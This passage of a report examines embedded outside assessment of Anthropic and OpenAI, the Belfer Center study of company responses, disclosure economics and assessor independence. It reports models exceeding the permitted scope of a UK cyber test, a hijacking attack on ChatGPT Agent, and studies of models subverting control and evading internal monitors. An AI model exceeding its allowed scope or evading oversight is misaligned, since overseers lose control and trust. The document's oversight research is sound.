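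METR could say this because it had also read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. Publicly, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. Privately, it put its central estimate just below two and thought the true figure was more likely to be lower than higher, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

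The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate, so calling it false would be unfair. But it left out the doubt, which mattered because the estimate was so close to the threshold. An assessor who reads the internal documents can easily find that a company was more certain in public than in private, which no test of a model over the internet could have shown. This may turn out to be one of the best arguments for embedded assessment.

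### OpenAI's first phase

On 22 October, after the Hugging Face investigation had become public, METR reported the results of another exercise at OpenAI, though the exercise itself may have taken place before the news. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks stress-testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents for misbehaviour. They found several new weaknesses in the system as it stood on and before 21 July. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working systems, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR has not verified this.

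On 16 November OpenAI announced a larger programme in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, the non-profit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. They will mainly assess alignment and safeguards while models are being trained or used inside OpenAI. The company promises them access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", such as source code, training data and versions of a model saved during training, depending on what each assessment needs.

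Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces a team of six for four months. They will investigate whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the mechanisms that keep them, or their successors, aligned and under control. The team will test four claims:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert these mechanisms.
- Strong tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
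- If a model reasoned about doing it, OpenAI could detect the reasoning.

Apollo Research will publish two reports, which will include the questions it couldn't answer. The third claim is the hardest to establish because an attempt could have left no trace in the records of what models did.

METR plans two assessments. The first covers misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. METR can set its own priorities within that run, and will see records from the monitoring system and versions of the model from different stages of training. METR and OpenAI have only preliminarily agreed on the second assessment, another test of OpenAI's monitoring.

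Transluce has published its terms in the most detail. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site from early December, during which Transluce will review how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. It will have access to a handful of models with their raw chains of thought, selected internal tests and many transcripts. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides on any request for further access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce accepts no payment beyond computing costs, equipment and workspace. It expects a broader assessment in early 2027, but the two sides have not settled the details.

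Goodfire's researchers will instead help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's own staff, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and that seems right. The work may well make the models safer, but it shouldn't count as an independent check on the company.

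### Redactions and staff conversations

OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can then explain how the redactions affected its conclusions. Transluce has a similar right and keeps editorial control of its report. If it disagrees with OpenAI about a redaction, it can take the dispute to the company's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The committee will also receive the complete, unredacted findings.

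Transluce may examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish any results about such models. This restriction seems especially serious because the Hugging Face incident began with models under internal testing, so the public will learn nothing from Transluce about the kind of model that has caused the most trouble. The committee will hear about the results, which is better than nothing, but the committee is part of OpenAI's own governance.

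The rule on conversations with employees is more unusual. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo Research as explaining that it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that part of the monitoring failed for a week and nobody investigated. Apollo Research could report this if it found the failure in the system's logs. If the logs no longer existed, it would need OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declined, Apollo Research could tell readers so and explain how this limited the conclusions.

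The rule has some merit, because engineers sometimes misremember or know only part of the story, and they may talk more freely if a casual remark can't turn up in a public report. But many concerns about a company's culture or decisions are never written down, so no document would confirm them. OpenAI would then be deciding whether to vouch for criticism of itself. Apollo Research's right to disclose a refusal limits this problem, provided that it can describe what OpenAI refused in enough detail to be informative.

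OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish their findings. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported in September that the company's principles for assessors included this, and the November protocols provide for "responsible disclosure periods". Such delays are standard for security flaws, which attackers could exploit before they are fixed, but they make less sense for findings about how the company makes decisions.

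### How the terms compare with the pledges

Amodei had promised outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, and Sam Altman then promised employee-like access at OpenAI.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors inside | Six METR staff; SecureBio and Accenture are also evaluators | Six Apollo Research staff; teams from METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Duration | Ongoing, according to the pledge | Four months for Apollo Research, six weeks for Transluce |
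| Access | Close to that of the company's own risk assessment team | Selected resources for each assessment |
| Control over publication | No veto; redactions in predefined categories | Redactions of confidential information; no public results from Transluce on internal-only models |
| Staff conversations | METR interviewed about 15 employees; Anthropic could redact non-public information | Apollo Research needs OpenAI's attestation or independent evidence |
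| Disclosure of limits | METR can disclose redactions and whether its findings depended on them | Apollo Research and Transluce can explain how redactions affected their conclusions |
| Result so far | Report of 5 November, with most of the key evidence redacted | No reports yet from the November agreements |
| Compared with the pledge | Mostly met on access; doubtful on openness | Not yet met |

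OpenAI's programme involves more organisations and covers more questions, and Apollo Research's four months should be enough for serious work. But the access falls short of what Altman promised. Transluce says the access it will get is "not comparable" to employee-level or employee-like access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found many AI safety researchers who thought the same about the programme as a whole. At a conference on the day of the announcement, Altman said that outside opinions on safety work would become "increasingly important and valuable".

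Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord, which asks for less than Altman pledged, and didn't mention his pledge. Mowshowitz reads this as a sign that the company may be retreating from the pledge, but welcomes the programme because nobody was forcing OpenAI to start one. It is too early to call the pledge broken, because OpenAI describes these agreements as a first phase and the assessment Transluce expects in 2027 could come closer to fulfilling it.

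Anthropic has done better on access, which was the core of Amodei's promise. It will take at least a year or two to find out whether the arrangement is ongoing. Its weak point is public reporting. Six people with nearly the access of employees can learn a great deal, but if Anthropic removes most of the important evidence from each report, readers will know only what METR concluded.

### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

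Embedded assessors depend on employees being willing to talk to them, and a dispute at OpenAI in October may have made employees less willing. The company dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, whom it accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported that the three had been involved in investigating the Hugging Face hack.

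The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October. A week later, the three researchers published an open letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, denying that they had mishandled sensitive information. Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) quotes their warning that statements about the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak" and afraid to work in ways that had until then been integral to the job. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), they also accused OpenAI of putting corporate interests ahead of safety.

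OpenAI replied on 9 October that the three had committed a "significant breach of trust". It said it had acted after an investigation and that the decision was unrelated to their raising safety concerns.

Outsiders can't tell who is right, because neither the information shared nor the rules that applied to it are public. OpenAI has to be able to enforce confidentiality, and no company would let assessors in if its employees could give them any information they liked. But if the three believed they were doing a normal part of their work, as their letter suggests, other employees may reasonably fear making the same mistake. Whoever is right, an engineer who isn't sure what the rules allow will probably say less to assessors, even in an interview the company has approved.

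The November agreements could help if they make clear to employees what they may tell an assessor. The attestation rule covers what assessors can publish. Employees also need to know that they won't be fired for answering an assessor's questions honestly.

### Other developers

No other frontier AI developer appears to have hosted an embedded assessment by early December 2026. Charnock and colleagues report that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support for the idea, but neither statement seems to have led to an agreement with an assessor.

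Google and Meta have gone somewhat further, but haven't let assessors in. Both took part, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in METR's pilot of early 2026. According to METR, each participant gave it access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. The companies also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast their models were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company before the public one, and designed the exercise so that it could repeat it periodically without waiting for a new model. The pilot let METR examine companies that hadn't promised employee-like access. But METR had to rely on what they chose to share, and couldn't check their answers against what it saw in the office, as an embedded assessor can.

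## Do companies act on what outside assessors find?

An assessment makes a model safer only if the company acts on the findings, and voluntary assessors can't force it to. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center on 18 November 2026, Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler tried to measure how often companies act. They examined 179 findings of significant risk and found no adequate public response from the company for 86% of them. This is good evidence that outsiders usually can't confirm that a company has acted. It is much weaker evidence that companies did nothing, because a company can fix a fault without telling anyone, or without saying who found it.

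### How the study arrived at 86%

The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They identified 1,120 distinct findings about frontier models in these reports.

The researchers classified 211 of the findings as adverse. An adverse finding had to be empirical, concern an identifiable model or developer, and point to a possible safety hazard under frontier developers' own published safety frameworks. The other 909 findings weren't necessarily reassuring, since some may have been too general to tie to a particular model or developer. Among the adverse findings, 179 also met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had defined beforehand, which makes it harder to suspect them of picking out findings that companies had ignored.

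They then looked for a "specific and proportionate" response to each of the 179 findings. A response counted only if the company publicly documented a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or an access restriction, and explicitly credited the finding. Only 25 findings had such a response.

| | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct findings | 1,120 | about 2.5 per report |
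| Adverse findings | 211 | 19% of all findings |
| Adverse findings that met the significant-risk criteria | 179 | 85% of adverse findings |
| – with a qualifying company response | 25 | 14% of the 179 |
| – without one | 154 | 86% of the 179 |
| Adverse findings with documented policy uptake | 40 | 19% of adverse findings |
| – involving binding action | 1 | 0.5% of adverse findings |

One advantage of judging companies by their own frameworks is that they can hardly object to standards they wrote themselves. But a danger that none of the frameworks mentions would not count as adverse, however serious it was.

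### Responses that the definition leaves out

A company can respond to a finding and still end up among the 154. This happens when only the assessor announces the fix, as METR did for some of the weaknesses it found in Anthropic's monitoring in March, because the company itself has documented nothing. It also happens when the company describes a new filter but doesn't say whose finding prompted it. Such omissions are probably common, because system cards often don't name the assessors. Brundage and colleagues also cite analyses in which the quality of companies' reporting has declined over time.

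A reasoned refusal, such as OpenAI's published explanation of why it declined some recommendations on gpt-oss, presumably doesn't count either, since it involves no mitigation. Refusing is sometimes the right response, because assessors with limited access or too little time can be wrong. A company shouldn't change its model because of a mistaken test, but it should still say why it disagrees.

The study needs its strict attribution rule because companies update their models and filters all the time. If any later improvement counted as a response to an earlier finding, nearly every finding would appear to have been acted on, and nobody could tell whether the assessors had made a difference.

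### Why there may be no public record

Some companies may not have known about the problem. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) explains that independent researchers lack legal protection and a proper channel for reporting flaws, so many never report what they find, or tell only one developer about a flaw that affects several. This can explain only part of the 86%, because every finding in the Belfer study was in a published report that the company could have read. But a company that receives no direct notice may well overlook one academic paper among hundreds. Companies also had little time to respond to the latest findings, since the study came out less than four months after the last report.

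Other companies may have fixed the fault quietly. A detailed description of a fix can help attackers find similar flaws, and a public admission that a safeguard failed could be used as evidence in a lawsuit. Staff may also see the change as routine maintenance not worth announcing.

The study that scored companies on their White House commitments had the same limitation. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies disclose AI risks, tried to reduce it by contacting the 178 companies it had contact details for, so that they could correct the record. Asking the developers about each of the 154 findings would be a natural next step here, although a company's private assurance that it fixed something would need checking. *Unmitigated?* also warns against the opposite mistake of assuming that a company that acknowledges a risk has done something effective about it.

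How well the 86% reflects companies' behaviour depends on how often they publicise their fixes. Dividing the 25 documented responses by the share of fixes that companies both document publicly and credit to the assessor gives a rough total for the fixes they made.

| Share of fixes that companies document and credit | Implied number of fixes | Share of the 179 findings |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25 | 14% |
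| 50% | 50 | 28% |
| 25% | 100 | 56% |
| 14% | 179 | 100% |

The study is compatible with every row, and nobody knows which is closest to the truth. But if companies acted on more than half of the findings, they must have left more than 72% of their fixes undocumented or uncredited. That is quite possible for small changes to a filter, though hard to believe for measures that customers would notice, such as withdrawing a model or restricting who can use it.

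### Fixes that companies have reported

In some well-documented cases, an outside finding led to a change. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes the company's work with the two government institutes under voluntary agreements. CAISI had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a user's behalf. According to the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop, OpenAI's engineers at first considered the flaws "useless" to an attacker because of the safeguards already in place. The outside researchers then combined the flaws with a known hijacking technique, which corrupts the background information an agent relies on, and took over another user's agent about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day.

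Outside testers can be worth having even when a company's own staff are competent. In this case, the engineers had judged each flaw against the existing defences, and their judgement turned out to be wrong when somebody attacked from a different angle. The working attack persuaded them, whereas a description of the flaws alone might not have.

The UK institute tested safeguards against biological misuse in GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent between May and August 2025. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI gave it non-public prototypes of safeguards and versions of the models without the usual protections. VentureBeat's *OpenAI's red team plan* describes a separate group of 16 outside researchers with doctorates relevant to biosafety, who submitted 110 attacks on ChatGPT Agent. Sixteen of the attacks exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds, and its engineers used the findings to make fixes before launch.

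Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* explains that both institutes tested several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which detect and block attempts to get round a model's refusals. They tested these on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release, and Anthropic says the findings helped it strengthen its protections. Because the institutes saw more than one version, they may have been able to check whether the later ones held up better.

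These reports show that companies sometimes act on outside findings, but not how often. A company chooses which successes to write about and has no reason to publicize a finding it ignored. Most of the cases also come from close cooperation, in which the testers had special access and the company expected to hear from them. Academics who publish papers about models already on sale have neither advantage, so companies could act on their findings much less often.

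A case from August 2026 shows how hard some responses are to classify. On 3 August, the UK institute told OpenAI that models from OpenAI and another company had sometimes gone beyond the permitted scope of a cyber test that began on 25 July. OpenAI publicly disclosed this, named the institute, and listed steps on monitoring, conditions for stopping a test, and incident reporting. Because these steps mainly concern how people run such tests rather than the models themselves, careful researchers could disagree about whether they are proportionate.

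### From a reported fix to a verified one

Even the 25 qualifying responses may not all have worked. The study's definition requires the company to document a mitigation, but outsiders still have to take the company's word that the mitigation solved the problem.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes CAISI, has partly supported the companies' accounts. It states that OpenAI and Anthropic published posts "describing concrete security improvements made as a result of CAISI's research and evaluations". This confirms the link between findings and changes that the attribution rule requires, but it does not establish that CAISI attacked the improved systems again and failed.

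*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) describes a stronger check, in which the company would document what it changed and why, and submit this to the assessor and to the body that oversees the assessor. The assessor would then retest the system in the settings where people actually use it, and check that the fix had not caused related faults elsewhere. For ChatGPT Agent, this would mean trying variations of the hijacking attack as well as the original, because a patch can block one attack but not similar ones.

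After such retesting, the assessor could confirm in a sentence that an attack which had succeeded half the time now fails, and the company wouldn't have to publish the technical details of its fix. Outsiders often don't get even that confirmation. METR, for instance, has not verified the repairs that OpenAI made to its internal monitoring after this year's stress test. Anthropic's safety policy doesn't provide for outside retesting either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the policy 90% for its commitments to share evaluation results but only 50% for replication by third parties, because the policy promises to publish key materials but doesn't require anyone outside the company to repeat the tests.

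### Findings that never become public

The Belfer study could count only published findings, and companies influence which findings are published. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over publication because they worried about trade secrets. An exit clause can keep a finding from the public altogether.

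These missing findings could bias the 86% in either direction. Assessors who test a model before launch may privately report a fault that the company fixes within days, and nobody publishes the finding. Leaving out such cases makes companies look less responsive than they are. But companies would be especially keen to suppress serious findings they don't intend to address, and leaving those out makes companies look more responsive. Outsiders can't tell which effect is larger without knowing what the private reports contain.

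Short public summaries also make it hard to judge a company's response. Charnock and colleagues note that a detailed report helps readers judge whether a proposed fix is adequate. If readers of a summary learn only that the assessor found "weaknesses in monitoring" and the company has "taken steps", they can't tell whether the steps address the weaknesses.

### How governments have used the findings

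Governments can act on a finding even if the company doesn't, but they have rarely forced anyone to act. The Belfer Center team documented some policy uptake for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

The export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 in June show how haphazard binding action can be. According to *Check Before Launch*, a report by Third Way, a US think tank that favours mandatory testing, another company found a way round the model's safeguards and alerted officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety evaluations. The order followed. Third Way objects that the government hadn't determined that Fable was riskier than other models, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities. (This is probably not the study's one binding case, since the finding came from a company, not an institute, university or evaluation organisation.) Outside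 findings can clearly have drastic consequences, but if those consequences depend on who hears about the findings, companies can't predict which faults they will have to fix, and assessors can't count on official support.

The Belfer researchers also compared the accountability structures around AI assessors with those of established oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They conclude that AI companies would respond more consistently under formal mechanisms for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up, modelled on those sectors. A voluntary assessor has to negotiate all five with the company it is assessing. If the company refuses to fix a fault, the assessor can at most say so publicly, if its contract allows.

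Assessors and AI companies have both tended to describe the assessor's role as advisory. The AI Security Institute wrote in 2024 that evaluators could help by acting as "a constructive partner" to developers, who might, for example, improve their safeguards after feedback on particular attacks. OpenAI's May 2026 playbook described outside evaluations as providing "additional evidence" for claims about capabilities and safeguards. An assessor in this role can be very useful to a company that wants to fix its faults, but has little power to make an unwilling company act.

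The comparison shows which powers AI assessors lack, but not how much the response rate would rise if assessors had those powers. That depends on how many of the 154 findings companies actually ignored. As of early December 2026, no company appears to have replied publicly to the study. If the figure is misleading, any of them could easily show this by listing the findings about its own models and stating, without technical detail, what it did about each.

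## Which companies will volunteer, and will they choose strict assessors?

A company with something to hide can stay out of a voluntary system, and a company that takes part can look for a lenient assessor. Economic theory gives some hope that most companies will take part anyway, because the public ought to think badly of those that don't. But this works only if people notice which companies stay out and can tell a strict assessment from a lenient one, and both are hard to do with AI companies.

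### Why silence should look bad

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom set out the basic argument in separate papers in 1981. A seller knows how good its product is and can prove it to buyers, but can't fake the proof. If the seller says nothing, buyers suspect that it has something to hide. The best sellers therefore disclose to distinguish themselves from the rest. This lowers the average quality of the sellers remaining silent, so the next best disclose too, and so on until only the worst have no reason to.

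As an AI example, suppose companies' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each company knows its own score, and an external assessment would reveal it exactly. The public values an assessed company at its true score and an unassessed one at the average score of all unassessed companies. When no company has been assessed, that average is 50, so any company above 50 gains from a free assessment. Once those companies have volunteered, the average for the rest is 25, so every remaining company above 25 gains by volunteering too. The average then falls to 12.5, and this continues until only a company at 0 has no reason to volunteer.

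A real assessment costs the company something in delay, staff time and exposed secrets. Call this cost c, in the same units as quality, so that a company of quality q ends up with q – c if it volunteers. Let t be the quality of a company that is exactly indifferent. Every company below t stays silent, and because quality ranges evenly, those companies average t/2. The indifferent company gets t – c from an assessment and t/2 from silence, so:

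t – c = t/2, and therefore t = 2c.

Companies below 2c stay silent. If an assessment costs 10, a company at 15 would get 5 from being assessed and 10 from silence, so it doesn't volunteer. A company at 25 would get 15 from being assessed, so it volunteers.

| Cost of assessment | Who stays silent | Value the public puts on a silent company |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Only a company at 0 | 0 |
| 10 | The worst fifth (below 20) | 10 |
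| 30 | The worst three fifths (below 60) | 30 |
| 50 or more | Everyone | 50 |

Even a moderate cost therefore deters the companies that most need an assessment. At a cost of 50 or more, even the best company gains nothing by volunteering, so the public can no longer infer anything from a company's silence.

### Where the argument fails for AI

Many people who use an AI model probably never ask whether an outsider has tested it. Suppose half of the public doesn't notice that a company is silent and values it at 50, as if it were average, while the cost is still 10. On average, the public then values a silent company at half of t/2 plus half of 50. Solving t – 10 = t/4 + 25 puts t at about 47, so nearly half of the companies stay out instead of a fifth.

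Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI completed METR's pilot in early 2026, but because companies could withdraw silently, outsiders can't know whether a fifth started and left. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the four on safety or capabilities, which is understandable because the pilot depended on their goodwill. But a careful company volunteers partly to be compared with careless ones, so without comparisons it has less reason to volunteer.

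A company may also lack a published assessment for reasons unrelated to safety, because assessments are harder for some companies to arrange than for others. All 12 evaluation reports that METR lists as partnerships concern models from OpenAI or Anthropic. xAI has given METR access and free use of its models, but the list has no report on an xAI model. Companies missing from the list aren't necessarily less safe, because METR can't test every model, some developers use other assessors, and a Chinese company might find it politically hard to let an American organisation in.

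The theory also assumes that an assessment reveals the truth, or at least that the public knows how strict it was. Suppose a strict assessor passes only companies with a quality score above 60, and a lenient one passes everyone above 20. If the public can tell the assessors apart, a strict pass implies an average quality of 80 and a lenient pass an average of 40, so companies above 60 choose the strict assessor. If the public only hears that a company "passed an external assessment", every pass implies an average of 60. A company at 90 then has no reason to choose the strict assessor, who will probably take longer and ask for more access.

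Finally, a company may not know its own risk. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that silence becomes less damning when the public can't be sure the company has anything to disclose. Suppose half of the companies in the example know their score, the other half don't, and disclosure is free. Companies that know they are below about 41 can now stay silent, because the public can't distinguish them from companies that have nothing to report. (At that threshold, the silent group as a whole also averages about 41.)

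This fits AI fairly well, because a company's private view of its own risk may not be much more reliable than the public's. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that training may have taught models to do well on the existing tests. When METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, it judged that a staff survey Anthropic had relied on provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the sample size and the framing of the questions.

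The seller in Grossman and Milgrom's models already has the information and only decides whether to share it. An external assessment often produces new information, so a company that fears a bad result can decline the assessment and truthfully say that it knows of no serious problem.

### The disadvantage of volunteering alone

A company that volunteers takes on disadvantages that its rivals avoid. It may release its model later, its lawyers have to worry that a court could demand the findings, and its faults become public. Because Anthropic let METR read its private risk report, the public learned that the company had sounded more certain in public than in private. Other companies may have done the same, but outsiders can't tell. A customer who judged companies by the number of published problems would punish the most open one.

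These costs come on top of the difference between what an assessment is worth to a company and to society, and they depend on what rivals do. Suppose an assessment costs each of two companies $20 million. Each gains public trust worth $35 million, but only if both volunteer, because customers want the whole industry to be open to scrutiny. If only one volunteers, it pays for the assessment and also loses business to its faster rival. The table uses invented figures to show each company's gain or loss compared with neither volunteering.

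| Business lost to the rival | Both volunteer | One volunteers alone | Its rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | +$15 million each | –$30 million | +$10 million |
| $30 million | +$15 million each | –$50 million | +$30 million |

When $10 million of business is at stake and one company volunteers, its rival does better by joining in ($15 million) than by staying out ($10 million). Both companies would like to be open, but neither wants to go first, so each may wait for the other indefinitely. A joint promise could be enough to get both to volunteer. When $30 million is at stake, each company does better by staying out whatever its rival does, and a joint promise would collapse unless somebody enforced it.

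The events of September 2026 look more like companies waiting for one another to act. Amodei committed Anthropic to outside evaluators without waiting for its rivals, Altman followed, and by the end of the month six companies had signed the White House accord together. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that shortly before the signing, a White House official had complained to Axios that the top companies "haven't agreed on anything". But promising to admit assessors is much easier than admitting them. Google, Meta and xAI signed the accord and have not yet hosted an embedded assessment, so they could still be waiting to see how their rivals fare, or they may just need more time.

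A company's position affects its choice too. A few weeks' delay does less harm to a leading company than to one trying to catch up, and a company about to sell shares to the public, as Anthropic was, has investors to reassure. The companies furthest behind have the most to lose from a delay and may have the smallest safety teams, so they could well decide not to volunteer.

### Who selects, pays and can dismiss the assessor

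The developer usually decides whether to have an assessment at all. Charnock and colleagues quote the current safety policies of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which both provide for external evaluation only "as appropriate". The developer then chooses the assessor, grants access and can end the arrangement. Who pays the assessor varies more. Donors fund METR, the British government funds the AI Security Institute, and Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture.

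Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture shows how close the financial ties between a company and its assessor can be. On 18 September Anthropic announced that Accenture would put evaluators inside the company to attack its newest models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic conceded in the same announcement that the money ought to come from a pooled fund or from government, but said neither source existed yet.

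Anthropic's candour doesn't remove the problem. A month later it wrote that evaluators should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture, which Anthropic pays and whose staff rely heavily on Claude, does not seem to fully meet that standard. Accenture does have reasons to be honest, since it has a reputation to protect and, as a large customer, an interest in knowing whether Claude is safe. But a harsh report could raise questions about its decision to use Claude so widely.

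An assessor's money can also come from a competitor of the company it assesses. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, uses this case to criticise AEF-1, an independence standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 research organisations. The standard bars financial control by the company under assessment but doesn't expressly bar control by its competitors. It would, however, require Goodfire to disclose any stake that Anthropic still holds. There is no evidence that Anthropic controls Goodfire. The gap matters because a competitor would benefit from a harsh report, or from what the assessor learned during the assessment. Elon Musk's suggestion that American and Chinese developers review each other's models has the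 same problem.

Letting developers choose their assessors can weaken assessment even if everyone is honest. Suppose all assessors report exactly what they find, but some investigate more thoroughly than others. If companies tend to invite back the ones that found less, the milder assessors will get more work and experience, and the strict ones may eventually close. Over time, the public would hear about fewer problems.

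### How an assessor can depend on a company without taking its money

METR acknowledges in its pilot report that its work relies on "strong working relationships with companies", and that this affected both the design of the pilot and smaller decisions. It objected to redactions only when they seemed fairly important, and it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. An assessor that didn't need to be invited back might have made a few of these decisions differently, though METR stands by its conclusions and any careful author leaves out weak claims.

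Hope of future access is hard to regulate because no contract has to mention it. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 can't address it at all. Hope of a job is easier to regulate because people can disclose it, but the standard's employment question covers only staff who work for the developer or a direct competitor during the assessment. An evaluator who has a job offer from the developer, or who left the company last month, can truthfully answer no. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

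Bak-Coleman gives the example of the METR staff member who discussed a job with Anthropic during the assessment published in November. To its credit, METR disclosed the talks even though the checklist didn't require it, but another assessor could follow the same checklist and not disclose similar talks.

Assessors and developers want the same people, so job offers are a constant temptation for assessors' staff. METR's Beth Barnes wrote in an online post that METR had to compete directly with the companies for staff while they were offering "skyrocketing" pay. She also acknowledged that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". Several companies were giving it free model access for general research, even when it was not evaluating anything for them.

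### The dispute over METR

METR has attracted most of the criticism, partly because it is the best-known assessor and Amodei named it in his pledge. Gyges considers its social ties the most serious problem. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated people at the firm under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest. Gyges argues that, by that standard, METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic.

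Gyges also traces some of METR's money to people with a stake in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving, a large charitable funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from investors in Anthropic. Its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Coefficient Giving funded the research centre where METR began, and later a programme at the think tank RAND that gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that the money would go to METR, but admits having no proof.

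Axios reported similar concerns two days after Gyges. According to Curi, critics had singled out people at METR for their closeness to the companies and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much of the work on AI risk. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR's spokesperson replied that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. This is a good answer to concerns about that investigation, but it wouldn't apply to any later assessment of OpenAI by the same investigator.

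*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) extends the criticism to the whole field. Wealthy people invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities fund assessors, and staff move between all three. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel about these ties if the companies were BP and Shell. METR's own conflict policy uses a similar test, whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have "materially less trust in the assessment", and many probably would.

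METR's funding rules partly address this. METR refuses payment from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of frontier developers or at their direction. In her post, Barnes said METR was then open to donations from such employees if they weren't senior decision-makers and their gifts stayed below half of its funding. Its current donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the UK's AI Security Institute, as well as funders connected with effective altruism. METR's *Updates* record about $71 million in new commitments over the six months to August 2026, so METR is unlikely to need any one donor enough to change a conclusion for them.

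AI companies give METR free tokens, which Gyges points out are worth many millions of dollars and are the main product these companies sell. METR needs tokens to test models, and it has no obvious way to profit from them. The more serious worry is that METR also uses them for its general research and engineering, which would suffer if a company cut off the supply.

Gyges' complaint about staff numbers is also partly right. METR had about 35 employees in September, while Anthropic has thousands, so METR can't watch everything the company does, but it can study a few important questions in depth. METR has also warned people not to expect more, saying in an earlier statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had not audited GPT-4 or Claude and did not claim to provide "meaningful oversight or accountability".

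AI companies and safety officials defend the close ties by saying that the research community has always been small, and that people who have worked at these companies are well suited to evaluating their models. This is true, and very few qualified people might remain if assessors had to meet the rules for accountants tomorrow. But it is a better reason to disclose ties and keep people with the most serious conflicts of interest off an assessment than to ignore the ties.

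METR's published work counts against the strongest version of the criticism. In May, METR found that Anthropic's case about automated research did not adequately support its conclusion and had serious problems of rigour. In October, Anthropic gave METR far deeper access than before, which a company seeking a lenient assessor would have been unlikely to do. This is only one case, however, and METR is so well known that dropping it after a critical report would have made headlines. A little-known assessor could lose its access for the same reason without anyone noticing.

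## How have voluntary inspections worked in other industries?

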